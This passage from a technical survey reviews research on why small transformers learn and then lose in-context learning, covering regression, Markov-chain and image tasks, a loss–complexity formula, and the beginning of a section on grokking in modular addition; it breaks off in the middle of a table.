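Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, reversed the order of the strategies. They trained a four-layer transformer on a version of Omniglot with two labels, where one of the two drawings in the context matches the query. The network relied mainly on in-context learning from early on when the dataset had 1,623 characters, but with 100 characters it first relied on memorised labels and only later on the context.

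This fits the requirement that ICL form first, but the task differs from that of Singh and colleagues. In this comparison, each character's label changed about 25 times on average during training, so memorised answers kept going out of date, while the context labels were right 95% of the time. These conditions favoured a return to ICL in a way that fixed labels would not. The preference score used by Ku and colleagues also can't distinguish CIWL from plain memorisation.

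Their explanation is that a network first adopts the strategy that is easier to learn. They measure a strategy's difficulty as the total loss a network accumulates while training on data that strongly favour that strategy. ICL was easier in Omniglot, but in a second task, predicting points on a sine wave, memorisation was easier and came first.

The experiments on cooperation show a weakness in this measure, because a strategy may be easier or harder to learn alone than when others are available. In the two-layer network, ICL was very slow to learn by itself but appeared early when CIWL was also possible, so measuring its difficulty on ICL-only data would not have predicted its early appearance.

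Ku and colleagues found that when the context labels were always correct, ICL remained strong to the end of training, even if the labels never changed. Singh and colleagues saw ICL fade under what seem to be the same conditions. The length of training may explain the apparent disagreement. Ku and colleagues trained on 6.4 million sequences (50,000 steps of 128), and ICL in the two-layer network was still active at that point. The networks and learning rates differ, so the comparison is rough.

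Ku and colleagues also ask whether early ICL might speed up later memorisation on complex tasks. It apparently didn't in the two-layer network, since blocking ICL had little effect on CIWL, but the task used there may be too simple to settle the question.

It is unclear how far the shared circuit extends beyond this small network, because Singh and colleagues carried out the swaps and transplants only there and repeated only the identical-image test at a larger scale. Even small design changes affected whether ICL appeared and lasted. In the two-layer attention-only network, ICL appeared with only one of the three position encodings they tried. When they added MLPs and used five drawings per class, ICL faded and then returned, so they restricted their main analysis to networks without MLPs, where the final strategy was clearer.

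ICL can also fade without this circuit. It faded in the network from *Softmax ≥ Linear*, which has only one attention layer and so no second layer to share. Wurgaft and colleagues also observed fading in the balls-and-urns task, where the general solution only has to count how often each colour has appeared, not find an earlier match for the current token. The loss of previous-token heads therefore can't explain fading in general. The toy model's broader idea, that a quickly learned strategy gives way to a more accurate one that takes longer to learn, could still apply to such cases.

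## Ridge regression that gives way to memorised tasks

Transformers can also lose a general strategy when they predict numbers instead of labels. In in-context linear regression, a network sees a few numerical examples of a linear rule and predicts the next value. The general strategy and the memorising one both have exact formulas, so researchers can measure how close a network is to each at any checkpoint. Carroll and colleagues used this setting to run the first detailed test of the loss–complexity account on a transition between two solutions in a transformer.

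### Two ways to guess a linear rule

A task is a list of eight coefficients, $t$. Each input $x$ is a list of eight random numbers, and its target $y$ is $t^\top x$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A sequence contains about 16 input–target pairs from one task, and the network predicts each target from the pairs before it. The loss is the squared error averaged over all positions in the sequence.

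Before training, researchers draw $M$ tasks from a Gaussian distribution, where $M$ is the task diversity. Each training sequence uses one of these tasks with new inputs and noise, so the network never sees the same sequence twice and can memorise only the tasks.

Ridge regression takes no account of which tasks are in the training set. It estimates the coefficients from the pairs seen so far:

$$\hat{t}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

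The rows of $X$ are the inputs and $Y$ contains their targets. The term $\sigma^2 I$ pulls the estimate towards zero when there is little data. If the task can be any draw from the Gaussian, no other predictor has a lower expected error.

The memorising predictor is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It averages the $M$ training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs so far:

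$$\hat{t}_{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\, t_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_m$ is the total squared error of task $m$ on those pairs. On sequences from the training tasks, dMMSE has the lowest possible expected error.

An example with two coefficients shows how the predictors differ. Suppose the noise variance is 0.125 and the training tasks are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The first input is (1, 0) and its target is 0.9. The prediction error is 0.1 under task (1, 1) and 1.9 under task (−1, 1), so dMMSE gives (−1, 1) a weight of less than one in a million.

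| Pairs seen so far | Ridge estimate | dMMSE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) → 0.9 | (0.80, 0) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| (1, 0) → 0.9 and (0, 1) → 1.1 | (0.80, 0.98) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| (1, 0) → 0.9 and (0, 1) → −1.1 | (0.80, −0.98) | (1.00, 1.00) |

After one pair, ridge has no information about the second coefficient, so it predicts 0 for the input (0, 1). dMMSE predicts 1. If the sequence comes from the training task (1, 1), dMMSE is right after one example, while ridge needs two. If it comes from a new task, (1, −1), dMMSE is off by 2. Seeing the second pair doesn't help dMMSE, because both training tasks have 1 as their second coefficient.

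With eight coefficients, the predictors disagree mainly over the first eight or so targets, before there are enough pairs to determine the task. The predictors also become more alike as $M$ grows, because the training tasks cover the possible tasks more densely. But dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge for every finite $M$, so a network that minimised its training loss would always end up implementing dMMSE.

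### The task diversity threshold

Trained networks don't always end up there. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-layer transformer for 500,000 steps at many values of $M$. With up to about 64 tasks, it matched dMMSE and did badly on new tasks. With more, it moved towards ridge and did much better on new tasks than dMMSE would, although its training loss was higher than it could have been.

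They located a task diversity threshold by varying the amount of training data while keeping $M$ fixed. More sequences per task brought the network closer to dMMSE below the threshold and closer to ridge above it. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for their main network and about 2,900 for a smaller one. Adding layers or width raised it. Weight decay lowered it, which fits Singh and colleagues' finding that a penalty on large weights can preserve in-context learning.

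Their training curves also contain an early sign of transience. In the smaller network, with $M$ up to 1,024 tasks, the distance from ridge reached a minimum and then grew again. The step at which it reached the minimum increased roughly as $M^{0.47}$, so with four times as many tasks the minimum came about 1.9 times later. With more than 1,024 tasks, the distance kept shrinking until training ended.

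Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, tested networks on new tasks throughout training. With 128 to 2,048 training tasks, the error on new tasks fell until it matched that of ridge regression, then rose, an effect they called "forgetting". These networks finished somewhere between ridge and dMMSE. With 64 training tasks or fewer, networks generalised partly or not at all, and with 4,096 or more they generalised without forgetting. Forgetting increased with the number of input dimensions.

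Panwar and colleagues suggested that a bias towards simplicity might be responsible. Carroll and colleagues point out that this bias could explain why a network first learns a less accurate solution, but not why it later replaces that solution.

### How closely the networks approach ridge

Carroll and colleagues called the effect "transient ridge" and studied it in a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. They trained copies of the network from the same starting weights, with $M$ ranging from 1 to 32,768, and one more copy with a new task for every sequence ($M = \infty$). Each training run lasted 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences.

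| Tasks, $M$ | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | dMMSE |
| 46 | 3,300 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 362 | 28,300 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |
| ∞ | 150,000 | ridge |

With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge and then rose to that of dMMSE. Networks trained on fewer than six tasks went straight to dMMSE. Three smaller versions of the transformer behaved similarly.

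Carroll and colleagues also looked for the detour in the networks' predictions on training tasks. They had built the task sets so that all networks shared one training task, and they recorded each checkpoint's predictions on 512 sequences from that task, which gave 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which these predictions varied most across all checkpoints of all networks. Plotting each run along the top two directions gives a path that can be compared with the positions of ridge and dMMSE.

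The first direction roughly follows progress in training. The second corresponds to the difference between ridge and dMMSE, although neither predictor was in the data given to PCA. When $M$ is small, the path goes straight to dMMSE. As $M$ grows, the path bends further towards ridge before turning back towards dMMSE, and above the threshold it goes to ridge and stays there. Predictions for the third to fifth targets, made when the network has seen only two to four examples, contribute most to the second direction.

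The plot's top two directions account for only 27.5% of the variance, so it doesn't show most of the variation. PCA can also turn pure random drift into smooth curves, and Carroll and colleagues warn that a turning point in such a plot isn't necessarily meaningful. They trust the turning points in their own plot because these coincide with the lowest error on new tasks. The paths also depend on checkpoint spacing, and using only evenly spaced checkpoints gave fairly different ones. Measuring the distance between a network's predictions and those of each ideal predictor is a simpler check, and it also shows which networks approximated ridge before moving away from it.

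All of this evidence comes from the model's outputs. Carroll and colleagues didn't identify the weights that produce the ridge-like predictions, so it is unclear whether later training removes that mechanism or reuses its parts, or whether another mechanism comes to outweigh it.

### Three predictions about loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues treated training steps as the samples in the free energy formula, so the balance should shift from simplicity to accuracy during training. They derived three predictions:

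- With few tasks, dMMSE should be both more accurate and simpler than ridge, so training should go straight to it.
- With an intermediate number of tasks, dMMSE should be more accurate but more complex. Training should approach ridge first and leave it later, after more steps the larger $M$ is.
- With many tasks, dMMSE should be only slightly more accurate and much more complex, so the network should still be at ridge when training ends.

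They then checked the assumptions about loss and complexity. The loss gap between the ideal predictors did shrink as $M$ grew. A formula has no local learning coefficient (LLC), so to compare complexity they used fully trained networks, with low $M$ to represent dMMSE and high $M$ to represent ridge. The estimated LLC of dMMSE began below that of ridge, rose with $M$ and overtook it at around the values of $M$ where transience begins.

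This crossing is the best evidence for the account in these experiments, because the set-up did not guarantee it. The timing is less informative, because a simple difference in learning speed would also make networks with more tasks leave ridge later, much as in the race between two circuits that Nguyen and Reddy described. Every sequence can help a network learn ridge, but only sequences from a particular task can help it memorise that task. Each training step included about 64 sequences from each task when $M$ was 16, but only eight when $M$ was 128.

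The closest approach to ridge comes at nearly the same time for 16 to 46 tasks, but almost three times later for 64. If the losses and LLCs change smoothly with $M$, the formula doesn't produce such a jump. Carroll and colleagues report one run for each value of $M$, so the jump could depend on the particular tasks or starting weights.

### Problems with the complexity measurements

Carroll and colleagues did not measure the LLC of the transient ridge solution. Their value for ridge comes from networks that were still close to ridge at the end of training, and these were trained on far more tasks than the networks that moved away from it. A network that passes close to ridge after 10,000 steps may make similar predictions with quite different weights, so its LLC, which depends on the weights, may also differ.

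The LLC may not be defined at that point, because a network that drifts steadily away from ridge regression while its loss falls is probably not at a minimum. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions that influence a network's development may not be the ones it finally reaches.

The estimates for dMMSE also have problems. With few tasks, the sampling chains at the final checkpoints hadn't settled, and if the sampled losses were still rising, the estimates are too low. Above $M = 32$, the estimates stop rising with $M$. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because the networks only approximate dMMSE at these values. The third prediction needs dMMSE to become much more complex than ridge, and the measurements don't show this. This method also can't measure dMMSE's complexity above the threshold, because no network there ends up at dMMSE.

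A more direct test is to follow the LLC during training. If a network moves from a simple ridge solution to a complex dMMSE solution, its LLC should rise as it leaves ridge. For some of the smaller intermediate values of $M$, the estimate did spike near the closest approach. For larger ones, the spike was weaker or absent, although the estimate stayed above that of the $M = \infty$ network. (The LLC isn't the only candidate measure, and Wurgaft and colleagues model this kind of transition with description length instead.)

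### A late fall in complexity

The missing spikes may be due to another change late in training. Hoogland and colleagues had earlier tracked the LLC in a smaller regression transformer with about 50,000 parameters. They gave it a new task for every sequence, so it had no fixed set of tasks to memorise, and ridge was the best possible predictor throughout training.

| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What they observed |
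|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | predictions that ignore the examples |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | predictions begin to use the examples |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | worse predictions on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | further decline on large inputs, more weights near zero |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | no significant change found |

Five runs with different random seeds went through the same stages. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales the network's internal numbers before the output, shrank to zero. Weights in the output layer shrank with them, and the network's prediction came to depend on only a few dimensions. Some attention heads had also settled into patterns that were the same for every input.

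Such a collapse can lower the LLC because other weights then stop affecting the output. If one layer stops using a dimension that feeds into a layer with 64 outputs, the 64 weights that multiply that dimension become flat directions. Each flat direction lowers the LLC by 1/2, so the total falls by 32. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the measured fall. They can't calculate how much, because the weights don't reach exactly zero and the normalisation complicates the effect.

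During this period, the network also became worse at in-context learning on inputs much larger than those typical of training. The later solution was simpler, by the LLC estimate, and slightly more accurate. If the estimates are reliable, they contradict the no-decrease version of "simple before complex". The loss–complexity account doesn't explain this change either, since its simplified formula would favour the later solution from the start. Hoogland and colleagues say that no current theory of neural network development accounts for stages like these.

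They also trained networks on limited sets of tasks and found that the networks first learned to predict with the average of their training tasks. With 16 tasks in eight dimensions, that average typically has a length of about 0.7, compared with 2.8 for a single task. It is dMMSE's starting estimate of the task, whereas ridge's is zero. The networks therefore memorise a little about their training tasks before they approach ridge, the general solution.

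In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, every network's LLC estimate fell late in training, possibly because of a similar collapse. For the larger intermediate values of $M$, the networks came closest to ridge near or during this fall. A move to a more complex solution could then raise the LLC while the collapse lowered it, so the total might show no spike. The missing spikes are therefore weak evidence against the account, but without them the account lacks support where transience lasts longest. Carroll and colleagues propose preventing the collapse and measuring again.

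### Networks that never leave ridge

The formula also implies that dMMSE should eventually replace ridge for any finite number of tasks, because dMMSE has the lower loss. But Carroll and colleagues saw no such change with 362 or more tasks. They consider four possible reasons but reach no firm conclusion.

The network may be too small to implement dMMSE accurately for so many tasks. In both sets of experiments, larger networks had higher thresholds, so capacity probably contributes. But 362 tasks can be stored in only about 2,900 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million parameters. The smaller network of Raventós and colleagues, which has roughly 200,000 parameters by the usual count for its design, still moved away from ridge when trained on 1,024 tasks. It had more layers, so depth may matter more than the number of parameters.

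Another possibility is that training was too short. With 182 and 256 tasks, the loss was still falling slowly when training stopped, so those networks might eventually have reached dMMSE. This explanation is less convincing above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found similar learning curves whether they trained for 500,000 steps or two million, and more data brought their networks closer to ridge.

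The size of the loss gap is also a problem for this explanation. Five examples give ridge no information about three of the eight directions in which the coefficients can vary, so its expected squared error exceeds the noise by at least 3. Five examples are usually enough to identify one of 362 known tasks, so dMMSE avoids most of that error. This position alone makes dMMSE's loss, averaged over 16 positions, more than 0.1 lower than ridge's. If each training step counts as one sample, then for the formula to still favour ridge after 150,000 steps, the LLCs must differ by more than about 1,250.

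The measured LLCs are unlikely to differ by that much. With the sampler settings that Carroll and colleagues used, the loss would have to rise by more than 40 on average to give an estimate of 1,250, but a network that always predicts zero has a loss of only about 8. Short training could still be the explanation if many steps count as one sample, but nobody knows how many.

The networks may also lose the ability to change, because the weights that collapse late in training might be ones they would need to build dMMSE. Carroll and colleagues note that the threshold lies very roughly where the closest approach to ridge begins to overlap with the fall in the LLC. Preventing the collapse would test this idea too. If the collapse keeps networks at ridge, some networks above the threshold should then move on to dMMSE.

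Finally, training may not follow the Bayesian formula. Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour of networks above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because a Bayesian predictor that knew the training tasks would use dMMSE. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the training may be non-Bayesian instead, because it doesn't follow the posterior over the network's weights as data accumulate.

The theory that treats gradient descent as a sampler doesn't help much here. The learning rate in these runs rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps, and every network that ended at dMMSE began to leave ridge during that time. In that theory, a rising learning rate favours simpler solutions, but the account requires the opposite. This doesn't refute the account, because the theory doesn't cover Adam, which Carroll and colleagues also used. However, a falling temperature can't explain why these networks left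 ridge.

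## Competing prediction strategies on Markov chains

In the regression experiments, researchers compared networks against only two solutions, ridge regression and the memorising predictor. Transformers trained on Markov chains, which generate sequences of symbols, can use at least four strategies, some of which appear only temporarily. One group has proposed a formula for when a memorised strategy replaces a general one.

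### Symbol frequencies and transitions

In a Markov chain, the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol just before it. For example, a chain might use the symbols A, B and C. After A, the next symbol is B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25. After B or C, the next symbol is always A. A typical sequence is A B A C A B A B A, and the network has to predict the next symbol.

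The unigram strategy uses only symbol frequencies. Five of the nine symbols are A, so it gives A a probability of 0.56. The bigram strategy uses the symbols that followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. Three Bs and one C followed the four earlier As. Adding one to each count, so that unseen transitions remain possible, gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 3), or 0.57.

| Next symbol | Unigram | Bigram | True probability |
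|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

On long sequences from this chain, the average loss is 1.10 for guessing evenly, 0.97 for the unigram strategy and 0.28 for the bigram strategy. Learning to count symbols therefore lowers a network's loss a little, and learning to count transitions lowers it much more.

### A unigram stage that slows learning

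Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences from Markov chains, mostly with two or three symbols. They drew a new chain for every sequence, so the networks had no fixed set of chains to memorise.

The networks began by giving every symbol equal probability. The loss soon dropped to the level of the unigram strategy, stayed near it for a long time, then dropped again to nearly the level of the bigram strategy. Their predictions were closest to the unigram strategy during the plateau and moved away from it at the second drop. When each symbol depended on the previous two, a network with three heads per layer went through four stages, ending with a strategy that counts triples.

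By the end of training on ordinary chains, the networks had formed what Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head. It attends to every token that followed an earlier copy of the current symbol (B, C, B and B in the example) and combines them to estimate the probabilities. One-layer transformers never made the second drop.

To find out whether the unigram stage helps, they also trained networks on chains whose symbol frequencies carry no information. One example is a chain that usually cycles from A to B to C and back to A, so that each symbol makes up a third of the sequence. These networks learned the bigram strategy much faster, without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The unigram strategy therefore seems to delay the bigram strategy. The evidence is not conclusive, since changing the chains may also change how much the network can learn from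 their transitions.

A delay in reaching the bigram solution is compatible with both the loss–complexity and the dynamical explanations of transience. In the loss–complexity account, an extra competing solution can only postpone the point at which the bigram solution has the lowest free energy. The case for a dynamical cause comes from Edelman and colleagues' analysis of the gradients.

### Why the second layer learns first

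They analysed a minimal model in which each earlier token votes for its own symbol as the next one. If the sequence so far is $x_1, \dots, x_p$, the score for symbol $i$ is

$$f_i = \sum_{t \le p} \mathbb{1}[x_t = i]\,\sum_j v_j\,W_{x_p,\,x_{t-j+1}}$$

The numbers $v_j$ represent the first layer and determine how much a token's contribution to the prediction depends on the token itself ($v_1$), the token before it ($v_2$), and so on. The matrix $W$ represents the second layer and compares those tokens with the current symbol.

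If only $v_1$ is non-zero and all entries of $W$ are equal, every token contributes equally to the prediction, which is the unigram strategy. If only $v_2$ is non-zero and $W$ is the identity matrix, a token contributes only when the token before it matches the current symbol, which is the bigram strategy.

Suppose all the weights start equal and there are two symbols. The first gradient step moves $W$ in the right direction, because its diagonal entries grow about four times as much as the others. The same step increases $v_j$ by an amount roughly proportional to $(T-j+1)(T-j+2)$, where $T$ is the length of the sequence. For 100 tokens, $v_1$ therefore grows about 2% more than $v_2$, although only $v_2$ is needed. Once $W$ favours matches, the second step makes $v_2$ the largest.

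If $W$ changes only slightly at first, it stays nearly uniform while $v$ tilts towards the current token, which approximates the unigram strategy. The order in which the gradient reaches the two layers explains this stage without assuming a preference for simplicity. The same order fits the transplant experiments of Singh and colleagues, in which a ready-made second layer helped the first to learn.

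The minimal model explains the order of the stages better than the length of the plateau, because in training it spent little or no time at the unigram solution. The evidence that the second layer forms first is also less clear in real transformers. But the analysis correctly predicted that, on the way to the bigram solution, the first layer would give more weight to tokens one, three or five places back than to those two or four places back. With two symbols, only looking back an odd number of places separates chains that tend to alternate from chains that tend to repeat. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in transformers shortly before the second drop, although only the token one place back matters in the final circuit.

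### Four strategies for a fixed set of chains

A network can also memorise chains if training keeps reusing them. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) drew between 4 and 2,048 chains on ten symbols before training, then generated each training sequence from one of these chains. They found that four strategies describe the behaviour of a two-layer transformer with MLPs.

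| Strategy | What it counts in the sequence | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | symbols | from those frequencies |
| Bigram inference | transitions | from those frequencies |
| Unigram retrieval | symbols | from the stored chains that best fit the counts |
| Bigram retrieval | transitions | from the stored chains that best fit the counts |

Bigram retrieval has the lowest loss on the training chains, and bigram inference does best on new ones. Unigram retrieval also predicts from stored transitions, but it chooses a chain by its symbol frequencies, so it can pick the wrong one. For example, a chain that cycles from A to B to C has the same symbol frequencies as one that cycles from A to C to B.

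Park and colleagues used three tests to identify the strategies. The first was to shuffle the sequence, which harms only a network that relies on transitions. The second was to test the network on a new chain, where a network that retrieves makes predictions closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of fresh ones. The third was to fit a weighted average of the four strategies to each checkpoint's predictions, and this average matched them almost perfectly.

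Networks trained on few chains ended at bigram retrieval, while those trained on many ended at bigram inference. Transience occurred mainly with 32 to 1,024 chains. With 128 chains, error on new chains dropped sharply at about step 600, when induction heads formed, then rose while error on the training chains kept falling. With 64 chains, the network went from unigram to bigram inference and, after about step 1,000, shifted slowly towards bigram retrieval. Park and colleagues fitted the weights only on sequences from the training chains, but they also predicted the rise in error on new chains.

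The order in which the strategies appeared depended on the network's design. With 128 chains and a different position encoding, the network used unigram retrieval long before bigram inference. Unigram retrieval stores 128 tables of 100 probabilities each, while bigram inference stores none. If complexity means the amount of stored information, the more complex strategy came first, which contradicts the claim that networks learn simpler strategies first. But bigram inference is more complex in another respect, because it needs an induction head.

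When Park and colleagues gave every network the same amount of computation, a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before bigram inference appeared. They think this is because wider networks memorise sooner. But Singh and colleagues had found that in-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks on the image task, so the effect of width differs between the two tasks.

### Which half of the circuit survives

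Park and colleagues looked for stored chains in the last MLP by finding the neurons whose outputs best matched each row of a transition table. With four training chains, the average mismatch was 0.09 for those chains and 0.17 for unseen ones, which suggests that the network had stored the training chains. With 64 training chains, the averages were 0.11 and 0.13, which is much weaker evidence of memorisation.

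*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* provides better evidence of what changes by disabling one connection at a time to trace the circuits on the same task. In both bigram strategies, inference and retrieval, the first layer attends to the previous token. For inference, the second layer attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. For retrieval, the second layer spreads its attention across the sequence and builds a summary of the chain, which the network uses to recall the stored transitions.

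When retrieval replaces bigram inference, the previous-token attention therefore seems to stay while the matching step disappears. The opposite happened in the two-layer network that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025. The later strategy on Markov chains still depends on which symbol came before which, while the later strategy on images does not. Both results make sense if training keeps whichever parts the new strategy can use.

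### Training as a change in odds

Park and colleagues' weighted averages describe each checkpoint separately. Wurgaft and colleagues wanted one formula for the whole of training. They left out the distinction between unigrams and bigrams, and treated training as changing the odds between one generalising and one memorising predictor. After $N$ training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

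$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and each $K$ is a predictor's complexity. The network's output should then be an average of the two predictors, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorising one.

The first term is the evidence for memorising. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain evidence in proportion to $N$, but networks make less use of each example. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss exceeds its final value by a power law, $A/N^{\alpha}$. They add up this excess over training and convert it into an effective number of samples, which grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$.

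The second term is a fixed preference for simplicity, with complexity measured by description length. A predictor's description length is the size of the shortest program that implements it. Nobody can compute this in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing each predictor's Python code, along with any data it needs, using four standard compressors and taking the smallest result. The memorising predictor must include every training task, so its file grows with the number of tasks. The exponent $\beta$ adjusts how heavily the formula penalises long programs.

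Suppose $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\Delta L = 0.1$ and the complexity term is 20. At 10,000 steps, $\eta$ is −10 and the network should behave almost exactly like the generalising predictor. The odds are even at 40,000 steps, and by 90,000 the network should have memorised. If the complexity term doubles, the switch moves to 160,000 steps, four times as late. Adding tasks raises the complexity term and shrinks $\Delta L$, so the formula predicts that the switching time grows faster than the number of tasks.

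### How well the formula predicts transience

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on balls and urns, linear regression and a two-label classification task, but not on Markov chains. They fitted three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, for each combination of context length, task dimension and MLP width. For each fit, they used 11 training runs with 4 to 4,096 tasks and held out a fifth of the measurements for testing.

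| Task | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 0.97 (R²) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

The last column compares the predicted weight on memorising with the network's measured position between the two predictors. The match is impressive for a formula with so few parameters. But the scores cover all the checkpoints, many of them far from any switch, so they don't measure how accurately the formula predicts when a switch happens.

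Wurgaft and colleagues report a direct test of timing only for balls and urns. The time to the halfway point did grow faster than the number of urns, but at the two highest numbers they tested, the switch came later than predicted.

The learning rate also affected how far memorisation went. With a constant rate, the networks levelled off before memorising completely. Gradually lowering the rate brought some of them closer to the formula, as expected if a lower rate makes training favour low loss over simplicity. The effect was fragile, appearing in linear regression when the rate rose for the first 500 steps before falling, but not when it rose for the first 5,000.

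Classification was the hardest task for the formula. Often only one or two of the task numbers showed any transience. In three of the conditions, the compressed files for the two predictors were about the same size when there were few items to memorise, yet the networks had a strong bias towards memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the generalising predictor's size by five in these conditions to get a good fit, and they describe this as a limitation of their measure.

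The formula also does not cover the start of training. At $N = 0$ only the complexity term remains, so the formula implies that an untrained network should generalise. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only once the network's predictions resemble a mixture of the two predictors. This means it can describe how a network loses a general strategy but not how it acquires one.

It is unclear whether memorisation always replaces other strategies eventually. According to the formula it does, as long as memorising has the lower loss. Wurgaft and colleagues found that regression networks with 256 or 512 tasks kept approaching the memorising predictor even while approaching ridge. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports a different result for Markov chains, where the lifetime of bigram inference grows roughly as $(M^*-M)^{-2}$. Here $M$ is the number of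 chains and $M^*$ is a fixed limit. If the limit were 1,000, bigram inference would last four times as long with 900 chains as with 800. Above the limit it would last indefinitely, apparently because the network can no longer store and recall the chains reliably.

### Description length and the LLC

The formula and the free energy expansion both balance loss against complexity, but the formula measures complexity by the description length of a predictor written as a program, while the expansion uses the local learning coefficient (LLC) at a point in a particular network's parameter space. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore have different LLCs.

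Description length has the practical advantage that researchers can calculate it for a predictor that no network has learned, such as the memorising one for regression above the task diversity threshold. However, it doesn't reflect how easily a transformer can implement a predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues left the code of the PyTorch library out of their files, so an operation that PyTorch provides adds only the few characters needed to call it, while a transformer may need several layers to carry it out.

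The two measures could rank solutions differently in several situations:

- With few tasks, Carroll and colleagues estimated a lower LLC for memorising than for ridge. Description length may show little difference, as it did in the classification task.
- If some weights stop affecting the output, the LLC can fall while the description length stays the same.
- In the one-parameter example of Lau and colleagues, a random lookup table has a lower LLC than the identity function, although the program for the table is much longer.

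The complexity penalties also behave differently during training. The free energy expansion multiplies the LLC by $\log n$, so its penalty keeps growing slowly. The penalty in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula is fixed from the start, like the contribution of a prior, which the free energy expansion puts among its lower-order terms. The success of their formula is therefore not direct evidence that the LLC controls transience.

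### Whether the formula explains the switch

The formula may only describe the transition, not explain it. It gives the odds of each predictor without showing why adjusting weights to reduce the loss would produce them. Wurgaft and colleagues concede that they cannot explain how gradient descent implements the tradeoff or how a network combines the two predictors. They reply that the formula's predictive success supports the abstraction, and that the formula applies where existing accounts of particular circuits do not, as in the balls-and-urns task, where no induction head forms.

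This reply has some force because the formula predicts measurements left out of the fit. But those measurements come from the same grid of task counts and training times as the fitted ones, so predicting them mostly means filling gaps between known points. A harder test would change how fast the network learns one of the strategies while leaving the loss and description length of both unchanged.

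Park and colleagues' experiments with position encodings come close to such a test. Changing the encoding delayed bigram inference, although it did not change the ideal strategy's loss or program length. The formula could fit this delay only with new values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Wurgaft and colleagues already needed new values for wider networks, where the fitted $\beta$ fell as the MLPs grew. The LLC depends on the architecture, so it could in principle reflect such changes, but nobody has used it to predict them.

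A good fit also doesn't rule out a purely dynamical explanation. Turnbull and Simon describe fixed-feature models that also move from a general rule to a memorised one, and suggest that networks that learn their own features may pick up the statistics of the tasks in the same order.

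## Memorisation that dissolves in modular arithmetic

In modular arithmetic, networks usually memorise their training examples first, then replace the memorised answers with a general rule, sometimes thousands of steps after training accuracy has reached 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The order is often the opposite on the image, regression and Markov chain tasks, where networks learn a general strategy first and later replace it with memorised answers.

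Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Modulo 113, for example, 70 + 60 = 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several small algorithmic tasks.

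Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP on 30% of the sums modulo 113, about 3,830 of them, and used the whole training set at every step. The network soon answered all the training sums correctly, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low for about 10,000 steps before rising to nearly 100%.

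### Addition by rotation

The finished network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency $k$, it represents the number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/113$. The attention and MLP layers combine these values with trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

to get the angle of the sum. The remainder needs no separate step, because adding 113 turns the angle through a whole number of circles. The output layer then scores every candidate answer $c$ by a weighted sum of $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$ over the frequencies in use. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

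Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives some scores for 70 + 60, assuming all five have equal weight.

| Candidate answer | Frequency 14 alone | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.0 |
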